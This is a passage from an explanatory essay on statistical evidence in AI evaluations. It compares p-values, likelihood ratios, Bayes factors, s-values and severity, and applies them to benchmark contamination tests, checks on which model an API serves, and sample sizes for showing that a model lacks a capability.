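At p = 0.05 this is 1/0.407, or about 2.5 to 1. The formula requires p to be below 1/e, or about 0.37. It also requires that p-values be spread evenly when the null hypothesis is true, which is only roughly so for counts, and that they follow the assumed pattern when the alternative is true. An alternative that doesn't fit that pattern can give a higher ratio, as the 52% alternative does in the example.

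*A response to critiques of "The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values"* (2019) uses the two-sided p-value and finds that the largest ratio at p = 0.05 is only around 3. One way to get close to this figure is to ignore the direction of the result, which doubles the probability under the null hypothesis and cuts the ratio from 6.8 to 3.4. All these figures are well below the 19 to 1 that a reader might infer from "95% confidence".

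But the comparison is less damaging to p-values in one-sided tests. Casella and Berger (1987) looked at the lowest probability that a Bayesian could reasonably give to a one-sided null hypothesis after seeing the data. For some classes of impartial priors, it equalled the p-value, and in other cases it was smaller. With the 52% score, for example, if every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable beforehand, the probability afterwards that the rate is 50% or less is about 0.023, the same as the one-sided p-value.

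So the criticism depends on whether the exact value in the null hypothesis deserves special attention. It does when the null hypothesis is that a model is guessing on two-option questions, because its success rate would then be exactly 50%. When an evaluator compares two different models, it is much harder to believe that their success rates are exactly equal. It then makes more sense to ask which model is better than to ask whether they differ at all, and a one-sided p-value is a reasonable guide to the answer.

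### What a Bayes factor adds

The hypothesis "the model isn't guessing" doesn't specify the true rate, so it doesn't determine how probable a score of 1,300 would be. To calculate a Bayes factor, the evaluator therefore gives each possible rate a weight, calculates the probability of the data at each rate and takes the weighted average. The weights form a prior distribution, or prior. The Bayes factor is this average divided by the corresponding average under the other hypothesis. If a hypothesis allows only one rate, no averaging is necessary for it, and if both hypotheses allow only one, the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio.

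If the evaluator gives equal weight to every rate between 0% and 100%, all 2,501 possible scores are equally probable, so the probability of 1,300 is 1/2,501, or 0.00040. A guesser gets 1,300 with probability 0.00216. The Bayes factor is 0.185, which favours guessing by about 5.4 to 1.

An evaluator might object that nobody expected a rate of 5% or 95%. Spreading the weight evenly between 50% and 55% instead gives a Bayes factor of about 3.6 to 1 against guessing, which reverses the conclusion from the same data. Rouder and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage. The wide prior gives almost every score a similarly low probability, and this counts against it in the Bayes factor without any separate correction. An evaluator who picks a very wide prior to express ignorance is giving most of the weight to enormous effects, which shifts the Bayes factor towards the null hypothesis.

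With the even 0–100% prior, the same p-value corresponds to a smaller Bayes factor as the sample grows. Kager and Meester give the example of a million coin tosses with 498,172 heads. The p-value against a fair coin is 0.00026, which most researchers would regard as overwhelming evidence, but the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1. They approximate the Bayes factor as √(π/2n) · e^(u²/2), where n is the number of tosses and u is how many standard deviations the result is from the number of heads expected with a fair coin. For a fixed u, and therefore a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

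Calculating the probability that a model is guessing requires both the Bayes factor and the odds, before the test, that the model is guessing. Those odds are separate from the weights inside each hypothesis. Two evaluators could agree that a model that isn't guessing probably scores between 50% and 55%, and still disagree about how common such models are.

### One-sided tests and coherence

Royall pointed out a paradox that arises when one-sided and two-sided tests are used at the same significance level. Suppose the model gets 1,293 of the 2,500 questions right, so that z = 1.72. The one-sided p-value for "the rate is at most 50%" is about 0.043. At α = 0.05, the evaluator rejects that hypothesis and reports that the model does better than chance. The two-sided p-value for "the rate is exactly 50%" is about 0.085, so the evaluator has no grounds to report that the rate differs from chance.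 But any rate above 50% differs from 50%, so the evaluator can make the first claim but not a weaker claim that follows from it.

In 1996 the statistician Mark Schervish stated a general condition on measures of evidence that p-values violate. If a model's rate is exactly 50%, it is also at most 50%, so any evidence against "at most 50%" must count at least as heavily against "exactly 50%". But the p-value can be smaller for "at most 50%", which would mean the evidence against it is stronger.

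People who use tests as decision rules have a good answer to this paradox. The one-sided test applies its whole 5% error rate to high scores, while the two-sided test applies half of it to low ones. The rules differ because the evaluator uses them to guard against different mistakes. The paradox arises only when people read p-values as amounts of evidence.

The condition is also too strict to settle the matter in favour of Bayes factors, because they violate it too, as Michael Lavine and Schervish showed in 1999. Suppose the true rate can only be 50%, 52% or 55%, with equal probability before the test, and the model gets 1,300 right. The Bayes factor for "52%" against the other two rates is about 13.7. For "52% or 55%" against 50% it is only about 3.7, although this second claim is true whenever the first is. A defender can say that Bayes factors measure how far the data change the odds,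 and the second claim started with better odds. The probabilities after the test do satisfy the condition, at 87.3% for the first claim and 88.2% for the second. But calculating the probability of a hypothesis always requires prior odds, and Royall wanted to measure evidence without them.

### The "free lunch" argument

Rouder and colleagues describe ordinary significance testing as an attempt to get a free lunch, because researchers claim evidence against the null hypothesis without committing to an alternative. They point out that if a hypothesis makes an event impossible and the event happens, the hypothesis is false, and no alternative is needed. The same reasoning fails when the hypothesis only makes the event improbable. Most Americans are not members of Congress, so if Jane is American, she is probably not a member. But if Jane is a member, it would be absurd to conclude that she is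 probably not American, since only Americans can be members.

The same mistake helped to convict Sally Clark of murder in Britain in 1999, after her two babies died suddenly. Prosecutors argued that the chance of two natural cot deaths in one family was about 1 in 73 million. That figure wrongly treated the deaths as independent. Even if it had been right, it would have meant little by itself, because double infant murders are also extremely rare. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber them by about 9 to 1.

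These examples are extreme because the alternative explains the data no better than the null hypothesis, or much worse. In a test of guessing, some alternatives always explain a high score better. In practice, it matters how often p-values and likelihood ratios disagree in ordinary research. Arno, Blackmore and colleagues (2026), in *p‐Values Are Not Evidence*, collected results from 130 papers in ecology and related fields and could calculate a likelihood ratio for 855 tests. Smaller p-values generally went with larger ratios, especially when the alternative had only one free parameter. In 15 cases the p-value was below 0.05 but the ratio was below 10, the researchers' cut-off for strong evidence. For simple tests, the p-value usually ranks results in a sensible order, even if it exaggerates how strong they are.

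Rouder and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't rely on Bayesian ideas. They argue that a good statistical method should get closer to the truth as data accumulate, and eventually be right every time. A test with α fixed at 0.05 can't meet this standard, because it falsely rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, whether there are ten participants or ten million. They suggest lowering α as the sample grows so that it never exceeds the probability of missing a stated alternative.

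In the worked example, with 55% as the alternative, the two error rates are equal when the cut-off is about 52.5%, halfway between 50% and 55%. Each error rate is then about 0.6%. The score of 52% no longer leads to rejection, which agrees with the likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson's theory allows this cut-off, so the argument is against using 0.05 for every sample size. It doesn't show that p-values are useless to someone who sets α with an alternative in mind.

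### The dispute over graded p-values

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values includes the principle that a p-value by itself "does not provide a good measure of evidence regarding a model or hypothesis" (its sixth principle, quoted in Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026, *E-values as statistical evidence*). This does not rule out using p-values together with other information. Several of the association's statisticians later recommended abandoning the phrase "statistically significant". The association then set up a task force, which argued that p-values remain valuable when researchers apply them correctly.

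In a paper published online in 2021, the statistician Stefanie Muff and three colleagues proposed, as a compromise, that researchers stop dividing results into "significant" and "not significant" and describe p-values in graded language instead. On their scale, a p-value above 0.1 is little or no evidence, one between 0.05 and 0.1 is weak evidence, 0.03 is moderate evidence, and anything below 0.001 is very strong evidence.

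Lakens objected that a p-value doesn't correspond to any particular strength of evidence. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value near 0.001 is as probable as one near 0.999, so a small p-value is evidence against the null only if it is more probable under some alternative. On the scale that grades evidence by p-value, p = 0.168 counts as "no evidence". But if the test has 50% power against an alternative, that p-value slightly favours the alternative, and if the test has 99% power, it favours the null. Three identical studies with p = 0.168 would together be significant at the 5% level, which would be odd if each contained no evidence.

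He recommended using p-values as Neyman and Pearson did. After a significant result, the researcher acts as if there is an effect until new data show otherwise, knowing how often the method leads to error. Researchers who want to measure evidence can report likelihood ratios or Bayes factors alongside the p-value.

One of the paper's co-authors, boboh, replied to Lakens in a blog post, *Why p-values should be interpreted as more than p-values* (2021). Boboh pointed out that the usual calculation of a p-value doesn't involve the alternative, so Lakens was defending one particular framework while presenting it as treating p-values as what they are. A researcher who only wants to check whether a model fits the data may have no alternative other than that it doesn't fit. But boboh agreed that a small p-value should be read in terms of support for an alternative. The paper's suggested sentences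 already did this, for example by reporting evidence that x has a positive effect on y. Boboh argued that in practice the alternative is often implicit but clear.

That concession leaves a smaller disagreement about whether an implicit alternative is enough. It is often enough for judging the direction of an effect, but Lakens has the better argument that it is not enough for judging the strength of the evidence. On the graded scale, the score of 52% would be moderate evidence that the model does better than chance. The reader would not learn that the same score is fairly strong evidence against a true rate of 55%, which might be the only rate anyone was worried about.

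The proposed wording for large p-values is also risky for safety evaluations. Muff and her colleagues would report p = 0.53 as "no evidence" of an effect. If the test had little power, a reader could easily take that phrase as reassurance.

### The cost of naming an alternative

Once evidence depends on the alternative, someone has to choose one, and the choice can determine which hypothesis the score favours. A developer who wants to show that its model is guessing could compare 50% with 60%. The score of 1,300 then favours guessing by about 23 trillion to 1. A critic could compare 50% with 52% and report, also correctly, that the same score favours 52% by 7.4 to 1.

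Letting the data choose the alternative isn't neutral either, because an alternative with many free parameters can fit noise. Arno and colleagues praise a study of Atlantic salmon that reported strong evidence for an interaction between site and breeding, with a likelihood ratio of 24.82, although the p-value was 0.38. Those two numbers are consistent with an alternative that has six extra parameters. Even if there were no interaction, fitting six unnecessary parameters would typically produce a ratio of around 20 (the logarithm of the ratio averages half the number of extra parameters, and e³ is about 20). The p-value is the better guide here because, unlike the maximised ratio, it allows for this flexibility. A Bayes factor would also allow for it, but would need a prior for all six parameters.

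Fixing the alternative in advance solves part of the problem. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a likelihood ratio of k or more in favour of an alternative chosen beforehand is at most 1/k. Chugg and colleagues derive this limit from the fact that such a ratio averages 1 under the null hypothesis, which also makes it an e-value. With Royall's threshold of 8, the limit is 12.5%, though the actual probability is often much lower. The limit is not guaranteed if the alternative is chosen after seeing the data.

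The evaluator also has to defend the alternative. Rouder and colleagues think researchers know more than they realise, because experience in a field shows which effects would be obvious after a few observations and which would be too small to detect. An AI evaluator can draw on the scores of earlier models, or of experts on the same questions. If the test concerns a dangerous capability, the most relevant alternative is the threshold rate p0, which the evaluator should already have justified.

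A new kind of task may have neither a threshold nor earlier scores. An evaluator can then report the likelihood ratio for a range of rates, as in the table for the score of 1,300, and let readers look up the rate that concerns them. This avoids hiding the choice of rate, but two readers who worry about different rates will still reach different conclusions.

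## What a test of a single hypothesis can show

Sometimes an evaluator has no rival rates to compare. For example, a model that should know nothing about a subject gets a high score, and the evaluator can't tell whether the questions leaked into its training data, the grading script has a bug, or the model learned the subject somewhere unexpected. People who defend tests of a single hypothesis think the evaluator can still usefully establish that guessing alone doesn't explain the score.

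### Fisher's disjunction

The reasoning behind a test of a single hypothesis goes back to Fisher. If a result that would be very improbable under the null hypothesis occurs, then either the null hypothesis is true and something rare has happened, or the null hypothesis is false. This is known as Fisher's disjunction. It must be true because it covers every possibility, but people dispute whether it gives anyone a reason to abandon the null hypothesis.

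Berkson thought a rare result was not evidence against a hypothesis unless some alternative would make that result more frequent. A defender of Fisher can reply that the evaluator chose the set of rare results in advance. If the evaluator decides to reject guessing only for scores that a guesser reaches one time in a million, the rule will wrongly reject guessing for about one in a million guessers. That rate doesn't depend on how models that aren't guessing behave, so the evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about them.

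The guarantee holds even in the example of Jane, the member of Congress. A rule that declares every member of Congress to be a foreigner would be wrong about fewer than two Americans in a million. But the rule is useless, because foreigners can't be members and so it never correctly identifies one. Besides a low error rate, the evaluator needs some reason to think that the result would be more common if the null hypothesis were false, though this requires much less than stating a rival hypothesis.

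### Testing a model that nobody can replace yet

The statistician David Cox called a test of this kind a pure significance test. In a 1974 textbook, he and David Hinkley wrote that such a test needs only two things: a number, calculated from the data, that has a known distribution under the null hypothesis, and a reason to think that larger values indicate a greater departure from that hypothesis of the kind that interests the tester.

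These tests are most useful for checking assumptions. Suppose an AI agent attempts a task 20 times, succeeds on the first ten attempts and fails on the last ten. If the attempts are independent and the success rate is constant, all 184,756 ways of arranging ten successes among 20 attempts are equally probable. Only two of them have as few as two streaks, so the p-value for the number of streaks is 2/184,756, or about one in 92,000. The evaluator can conclude that the attempts were not independent or the success rate was not constant, and should stop using calculations that assume both.

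A low p-value doesn't show why the data fit the hypothesis poorly. A tool may have broken halfway through the evaluation, or the provider may have changed the AI model. An evaluator who had to assign a probability to every such fault before testing would never finish the list, and would keep using a bad statistical model in the meantime. George Box, who favoured Bayesian methods for estimation, argued in 1980 that scientists still need significance tests to criticise their models.

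### Cousineau's case for dropping alternatives

Cousineau (2025), in *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses*, wants teachers to stop mentioning an alternative when they introduce these tests. He observes that the rejection limits of the t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, depend only on the null hypothesis, the significance level and the sample sizes. The usual alternative, that the averages differ, is not used to calculate them.

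Cousineau thinks that stating an alternative hypothesis is unnecessary and causes mistakes. Students who see two opposite hypotheses assume they must accept one of them, so they accept the null hypothesis when they can't reject it. He says the test can only rule out the null hypothesis or leave researchers as ignorant as they were. On this view, a non-significant result can't be a false negative, because someone who suspends judgement hasn't made a claim that could be wrong. He keeps alternative hypotheses for choosing the sample size, and for a separate procedure, based on Neyman and Pearson's, in which both hypotheses are exact and the data can reject either.

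This is good advice for anyone tempted to report "no significant difference" as proof of safety. But a developer eventually has to decide whether to release a model. If it releases the model after an inconclusive test, it is acting as though the capability were absent, which can be a mistake. The developer can't learn how probable that mistake was from a test that can only reject the null hypothesis or fail to reject it.

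Cousineau's own derivation also weakens his claim, because the alternative he removes from the stated hypotheses still determines what the test measures. He derives the t-test by comparing two models of the data. The first lets the averages of the two groups differ, the second forces them to be equal, and both assume that the groups have the same spread. The test measures how much worse the second model fits the data, so it has little ability to detect differences other than a difference in averages. If an AI model helped some participants and confused others, leaving the average unchanged, this t-test would usually find nothing.

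### Compressing a string of coin flips

Chugg and colleagues discuss a test whose alternative is much harder to find. In 2005 Ryabko and Monarev showed that ordinary compression programs such as zip could substantially shorten the output of standard random number generators. Such shortening is strong evidence that the output wasn't random, and one can calculate how strong.

The null hypothesis is that a string of n bits came from independent flips of a fair coin, so all 2^n strings are equally probable. A lossless compressor assigns each string x a codeword of length L(x), from which one can recover the string. Assume also that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. A result called Kraft's inequality then limits how many short codewords there can be:

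Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summed over all strings x

A string that the compressor shortens by at least k bits has a codeword of at most n − k bits, so it adds at least 2^(−(n−k)) to this sum. Since the sum can't exceed 1, there are at most 2^(n−k) such strings. Dividing by the 2^n equally probable strings gives

P(at least k bits saved, if the flips are fair) ≤ 2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k)

A saving of 20 bits therefore has a probability of at most 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million, however long the string is.

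A compressor that shortens some strings must lengthen others. For example, a toy compressor for four-bit strings could write 0000 as 0 and every other string as a 1 followed by the string. This saves three bits on one string and adds one bit to each of the other fifteen. If all sixteen strings are equally likely, the chance of saving three bits is 1/16, which is within the limit of 1/8.

The limit holds only if the tester picks the compressor before seeing the string and counts everything needed to decompress it. Someone who tries eight compressors and reports the best one has to multiply the limit by eight, so the probability of a 20-bit saving is then at most 1 in 131,000.

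If zip shortens a string by 20 bits, the tester can reject the hypothesis that the string came from fair coin flips. The saving shows that the string contains some pattern, which zip's codewords are a convenient way to measure, but it doesn't show that the source works like zip.

### Whether the choice of test implies an alternative

A critic can answer that the test did have an alternative hypothesis, which is the distribution defined by the compressor's codeword lengths. Under this distribution, each string x has probability 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the length of its codeword in bits (strictly, the probabilities may add up to less than 1). A string that the compressor shortened by exactly 20 bits is 2^20 times as probable under this distribution as under fair coin flips, so the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

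Chugg and colleagues accept the mathematics and add that "every e-variable defines an implicit alternative". An e-variable is the rule that produces an e-value. An ordinary significance test defines an implicit alternative too. On the 100-question test, a guesser reaches the cut-off of 33 with probability 0.045. Suppose the result is given a value of 22 if the model reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. A guesser's average value is then about 1, as it should be for an e-value. The matching alternative is a guesser's distribution with every score below 33 removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Each score of 33 or more is about 22 times as probable under this alternative as under guessing.

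But this alternative describes a model that picks its answers at random and yet never gets fewer than 33 right. No evaluator believes such a model exists. One can always construct a distribution that a test favours, but that doesn't mean the tester had it in mind or should now believe it. Chugg and colleagues say that evidence against the null hypothesis counts as evidence for the alternative only when the alternative is a genuine hypothesis about the world. A supporter of the law of likelihood could correctly reply that the law implies only that the data support zip's distribution more than they support fair coin flips.

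The evaluator did choose to count high scores as evidence against guessing, and critics are right that every test needs a choice of this kind. Without one, an evaluator could reject guessing because the score landed exactly in the middle, as in Neyman's example. But this choice isn't a rival hypothesis, because it doesn't give the probability of any score if the model isn't guessing. It specifies the scores to count, and that is enough to calculate a p-value but not a likelihood ratio or power.

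A failure to reject a hypothesis is evidence only against the departures that the test could have detected. Zip, for example, detects repeated sequences and unequal frequencies. It can't compress the binary digits of π, although a short program can generate them all, so a tester who reported that the digits were random because zip couldn't compress them would be wrong. Interpreting a negative result therefore does require stating which alternatives the test would have detected.

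### Likelihood functions and bits of surprise

Lew's defense of p-values concedes more to the critics. He simulated a million t-tests with ten subjects in each group and true differences between the groups ranging from −4 to 4 standard deviations, then looked at which true differences had produced a particular p-value. A two-sided p-value of 0.01 supports a difference of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no difference, and a difference of 2 about six times as strongly.

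The p-value, the sample size and the direction of the result together identify a curve of this kind, called a likelihood function. Lew concludes that p-values are useful because they identify these curves, and that a p-value has no fixed meaning without the sample size. For example, suppose a model scored above chance on 2,500 two-option questions, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023. A reader can work out that it got about 1,300 right, and from that calculate the likelihood ratio between any two success rates. This is a good reason to keep p-values, but the evidence is in the comparisons between rates, as Royall would have said, and the p-value only helps the reader calculate them.

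The epidemiologist Sander Greenland proposed a different aid in 2019. He converts the p-value into bits of surprise, also called an s-value:

s = −log₂(p)

A result with s bits is as surprising as s heads in a row from a coin that one believed to be fair. A p-value of 0.05 is only 4.3 bits, or slightly more surprising than four heads in a row. The bits in the compression example are the same unit, because a saving of k bits has a probability of at most 2^(−k) and so carries at least k bits of surprise. The conversion can also be applied to the earlier scores, with one-sided p-values for the shorter test and two-sided ones for the longer:

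| Score | Hypothesis tested | p-value | Bits against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 of 100 | 25% | 0.028 | 5.2 |
| 40 of 100 | 25% | 0.0007 | 10.5 |
| 1,300 of 2,500 | 50% | 0.046 | 4.4 |
| 1,300 of 2,500 | 55% | 0.0026 | 8.6 |

Converting p-values to bits adds no information, but it makes them harder to misread, since few people would mistake 4.3 bits for the probability of a hypothesis. The last two rows also suggest a reply to Lindley's paradox. Someone interested in a rate of 55% can test it as another null hypothesis, and will find that the data fit it even worse than they fit 50%. Neither test compares the two rates, but the reader can compare them using both results.

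### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo develops this idea into a general account of evidence. Under her severity requirement, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

With a score of 1,300, the claim that the model's true rate is above 51% has a severity of 0.84, because a model with a true rate of exactly 51% would average 1,275 correct answers and score below 1,300 about 84% of the time. For a claim that the true rate is below some value, the severity is how often a model with exactly that rate would score above 1,300.

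| Claim about the true rate | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| Above 50% | 0.977 |
| Above 51% | 0.84 |
| Above 52% | 0.50 |
| Below 53% | 0.84 |
| Below 55% | 0.999 |

The result is good evidence that the model does better than chance, and stronger evidence that its rate is below 55%. It is poor evidence that the rate is above 52%. Reporting these three conclusions is more informative than reporting only "significant at the 5% level", and it avoids the mistake of treating a significant result as evidence for a large effect.

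Severity does reintroduce alternatives, as a series of possible discrepancies from the null hypothesis, and an evaluator who reports only the first row leaves out most of what the data show. But the evaluator doesn't have to choose one discrepancy in advance or give each a prior weight. The severity of "above 51%" is 1 minus the one-sided p-value for "at most 51%", so the calculation is still a set of separate tests, each using a single hypothesis. For the same reason, Goodman's objection to counting unobserved scores applies to severity as much as to p-values.

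The calculation needs a scale on which the discrepancies lie. Success rates have one, but there is no obvious scale for the ways a string of bits can fail to be random, or for possible explanations of a high score such as a leak, a grading bug and real knowledge. Mayo's requirement still applies informally. If a leak would have produced the same high score, the claim that the model knows the subject would have passed the test even if it were false. Rejecting the hypothesis that the model was guessing therefore gives little support to that claim until the evaluator has tested for a leak.

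### Agreeing to reject guessing

A practical argument for testing a single hypothesis is that evaluators can agree exactly on what guessing predicts, even if they disagree about everything else. If they weight leaks, bugs and several kinds of knowledge differently, they will calculate different Bayes factors against guessing, and splitting the possibilities more finely may only give them more to argue about. But if they keep testing until the results would be an absurd coincidence if the model were guessing, they should all reject guessing, whatever they believe instead.

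The argument works if the coincidence is extreme enough. Suppose two evaluators were nearly certain, before seeing the result, that the model was guessing. One thought there was one chance in a thousand that the questions had leaked, and that a leak would produce a result this extreme half the time. The other thought a leak was impossible but allowed one chance in a million of a grading bug, which would produce such a result 1% of the time.

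| Probability of such a result if the model is guessing | Evaluator who suspects a leak | Evaluator who suspects a bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Guessing favoured, 20 to 1 | Guessing favoured, a million to 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | Leak favoured, 500 million to 1 | Bug favoured, 10,000 to 1 |

They both reasonably keep believing the answers were guesses after the weaker result, but reject that explanation after the stronger one, even though they disagree completely about the reason. Evaluators of AI models can often get results this strong because they can easily run more questions. If a model kept scoring 34% on four-option questions, the p-value would be below one in a billion after 1,000 questions.

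The likelihood school can say that the table supports its own view. Each evaluator rejected the hypothesis that the model was guessing because a rival explanation fit the result far better, and the two evaluators had different rivals in mind. If neither had believed in any rival, they would have had to accept even a one-in-a-trillion result as a coincidence. On this view, no p-value is small enough to justify rejecting a hypothesis in every case. In the Sally Clark case, a probability of one in 73 million did not prove guilt, because the rival explanation, double murder, was even rarer.

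In the comments on *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, an online post about coin flips, one commenter says that showing the null hypothesis to be false is "an easier task" than showing that a specific alternative is more likely. Another maintains that only the observed likelihood ratio matters. The two approaches differ little in simple coin problems, where the first commenter estimates that flips with a p-value below 0.001 would also favour some mildly biased coin by something like 100 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the right reason for people to change their minds, but testing the null hypothesis alone is still useful in practice, because people can agree to reject guessing as an explanation without first agreeing on what to believe instead.

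### Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data

AI researchers use tests like these to find out whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer this from the model's behaviour. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) do so by looking at the order of the benchmark's questions.

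The order of questions in many benchmarks is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should have no preference for the published order, but one that has memorised it may find that order more probable than others. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

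If the published order ranks above all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Getting p down to one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles. The researchers therefore also split the file into 50 pieces, compared the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffles, and combined the differences in a t-test.

They state an alternative, that the model depends on the dataset, but it is too vague to use for calculating the test's power. They point out that a model could contain an encrypted copy of the benchmark, which would probably go undetected. So they created specific alternatives by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test gave p-values near zero for all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, but it missed all three that appeared only once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further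 experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Those experiments matter most when the test finds no contamination. Oren and colleagues checked four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination. They acknowledge that failing to reject the null hypothesis isn't direct evidence for it, but argue from their experiments that the models probably hadn't seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. This is the right kind of argument, but it assumes that the tested models memorise about as well as the model in the experiments. Larger models tend to memorise more, though they also train on far more text.

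The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions called ARC-Easy. The researchers reported 38 p-values, including those for a control model. Bonferroni's correction for 38 tests would set the significance level at 0.0013. The researchers treat the result as borderline.

A rejection can also result from the order of the questions in a file. If similar questions are next to each other, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen it. MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, consists of 57 files, and the researchers excluded 14 because the test flagged them for models that could not have seen them. The null hypothesis, that the model is independent of the dataset, was true for those control models, so the flags were false alarms. The researchers suspect that the order in those files isn't arbitrary, which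 would violate the assumption behind the p-value.

This makes other uses of the test harder to interpret. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which compares models across many languages, applied the test at a significance level of 0.001 and reported contamination in every model tested except the basic version of Gemma. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, a model might prefer that order even if it had never seen the dataset. Testing a control model known not to have seen the dataset would help settle this.

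Even a sound rejection doesn't show how many copies the model saw, whether it remembers the answers, or how many points the exposure added to its score. A model can also pass the test after training on paraphrased questions, or on the textbooks the questions came from, because the test only detects memory of the published order.

### Testing which model an API serves

Outside evaluators often use a model through an API, a service that takes prompts and returns the model's answers. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, set it up incorrectly or added a hidden watermark to its text. In any of these cases, the evaluator is testing something other than the model they meant to test.

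Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test the null hypothesis that the API's answers have the same distribution as those of the original model. They don't specify how the answers might differ. The test compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matching characters. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. The measured distance is

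distance = matches within source A + matches within source B − 2 × matches between A and B

Suppose each answer is one letter. The original model writes X or Y with equal probability, and the API writes X 90% of the time and Y 10%. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.50, two from the API with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. It would be zero if the sources were identical. To get a p-value, the tester repeatedly draws both samples from the original model and counts how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one.

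The choice of what counts as a match makes a test more sensitive to some differences than to others, even when no alternative is stated. Counting only identical answers as matches would detect any difference given enough data, but a small sample of long answers may contain no identical pairs. Counting whether each answer is correct would detect only changes in accuracy. Comparing answers position by position can miss some differences, but it worked best in Gao and colleagues' simulations. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, its median power was 77.4% against various compressed and watermarked models. Its power was much lower when the only change was to store the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

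They then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. To allow for 16-bit storage, they flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, did.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) challenges the reliability of such results. When providers substituted compressed versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. At a 5% significance level, a power of 0.05 means the test rejects no more often than it would if nothing had changed. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even on the reputable service Together.ai, and attributed them to differences in the software that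 runs the models. All of Together.ai's services had passed the earlier test. The earlier paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

The two papers' power figures are consistent, since power depends on the models and on what the provider changed. The false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse a provider. If different software changes the distribution of answers, the test is right to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are identical, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the provider has swapped the model.

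Later work changes what the tester compares. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer from the API for each prompt and ranks it against about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two sources are the same, every rank should be equally common. *DiFR* notes that this method and Gao's both check the overall distribution of answers, without a random seed shared with the provider. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the distance test to compare which tools AI agents choose in a set of standard situations. With enough samples, it can detect any difference in those choices, but a substitute model that chose the same tools would pass.

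When a test flags an API, a safety evaluator learns that results from it may not apply to the original model, but not whether the served model is more or less capable. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance between models' answers and the difference in their accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.39), partly because models can fail in different ways. In one case, Perplexity's model wrote incorrect code and a heavily compressed version of the same model wrote nonsense. Their answers were far apart, although both got almost every problem wrong.

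## Testing the claim that a model lacks a capability

A developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability is claiming that its success rate is below some threshold, p0. Nobody can test that claim until someone has chosen p0. By contrast, someone who suspects that an API serves the wrong model can run a useful test without specifying which other model it might serve.

The evaluator then takes "the rate is at least p0" as the null hypothesis and decides on a significance level, α, and a number of trials, n. If the model succeeds k times, the p-value is

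p = P(k or fewer successes in n trials, if the true rate is exactly p0)

In a spreadsheet, =BINOM.DIST(k,n,p0,TRUE) gives this probability. As before, the calculation uses exactly p0 because any higher rate would give a smaller probability. If p is no greater than α, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and can claim that the rate is below p0. Statisticians call this the exact binomial test because it adds up the binomial probabilities instead of approximating them. The common normal approximation is unreliable when successes are few.

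### Clean results and the rule of three

The simplest case is a clean result, a set of trials with no successes. A model with a true rate of p0 fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p0)^n, so this is the p-value. To reject the null hypothesis, the evaluator needs

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p0), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

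With α = 0.05 and p0 = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 trials.

| Threshold rate p0 | Trials needed, all failures (α = 0.05) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 40 failed break-ins in the earlier example were too few to show that the success rate is below 5%. At this significance level, that takes at least 59 trials, even if every attempt fails.

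An evaluator who has already seen no successes in n trials can calculate which success rates that result rules out. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the success rate p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 40 failures, the exact bound is 7.2% and the rule gives 7.5%. A model with a success rate of 3/n would average three successes in n trials, and its chance of having none would be about 5%.

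Each tenfold reduction in p0 therefore takes ten times as many trials. Running three thousand trials is cheap for multiple-choice questions but expensive for a task that takes a model several hours.

### How often a safe model passes

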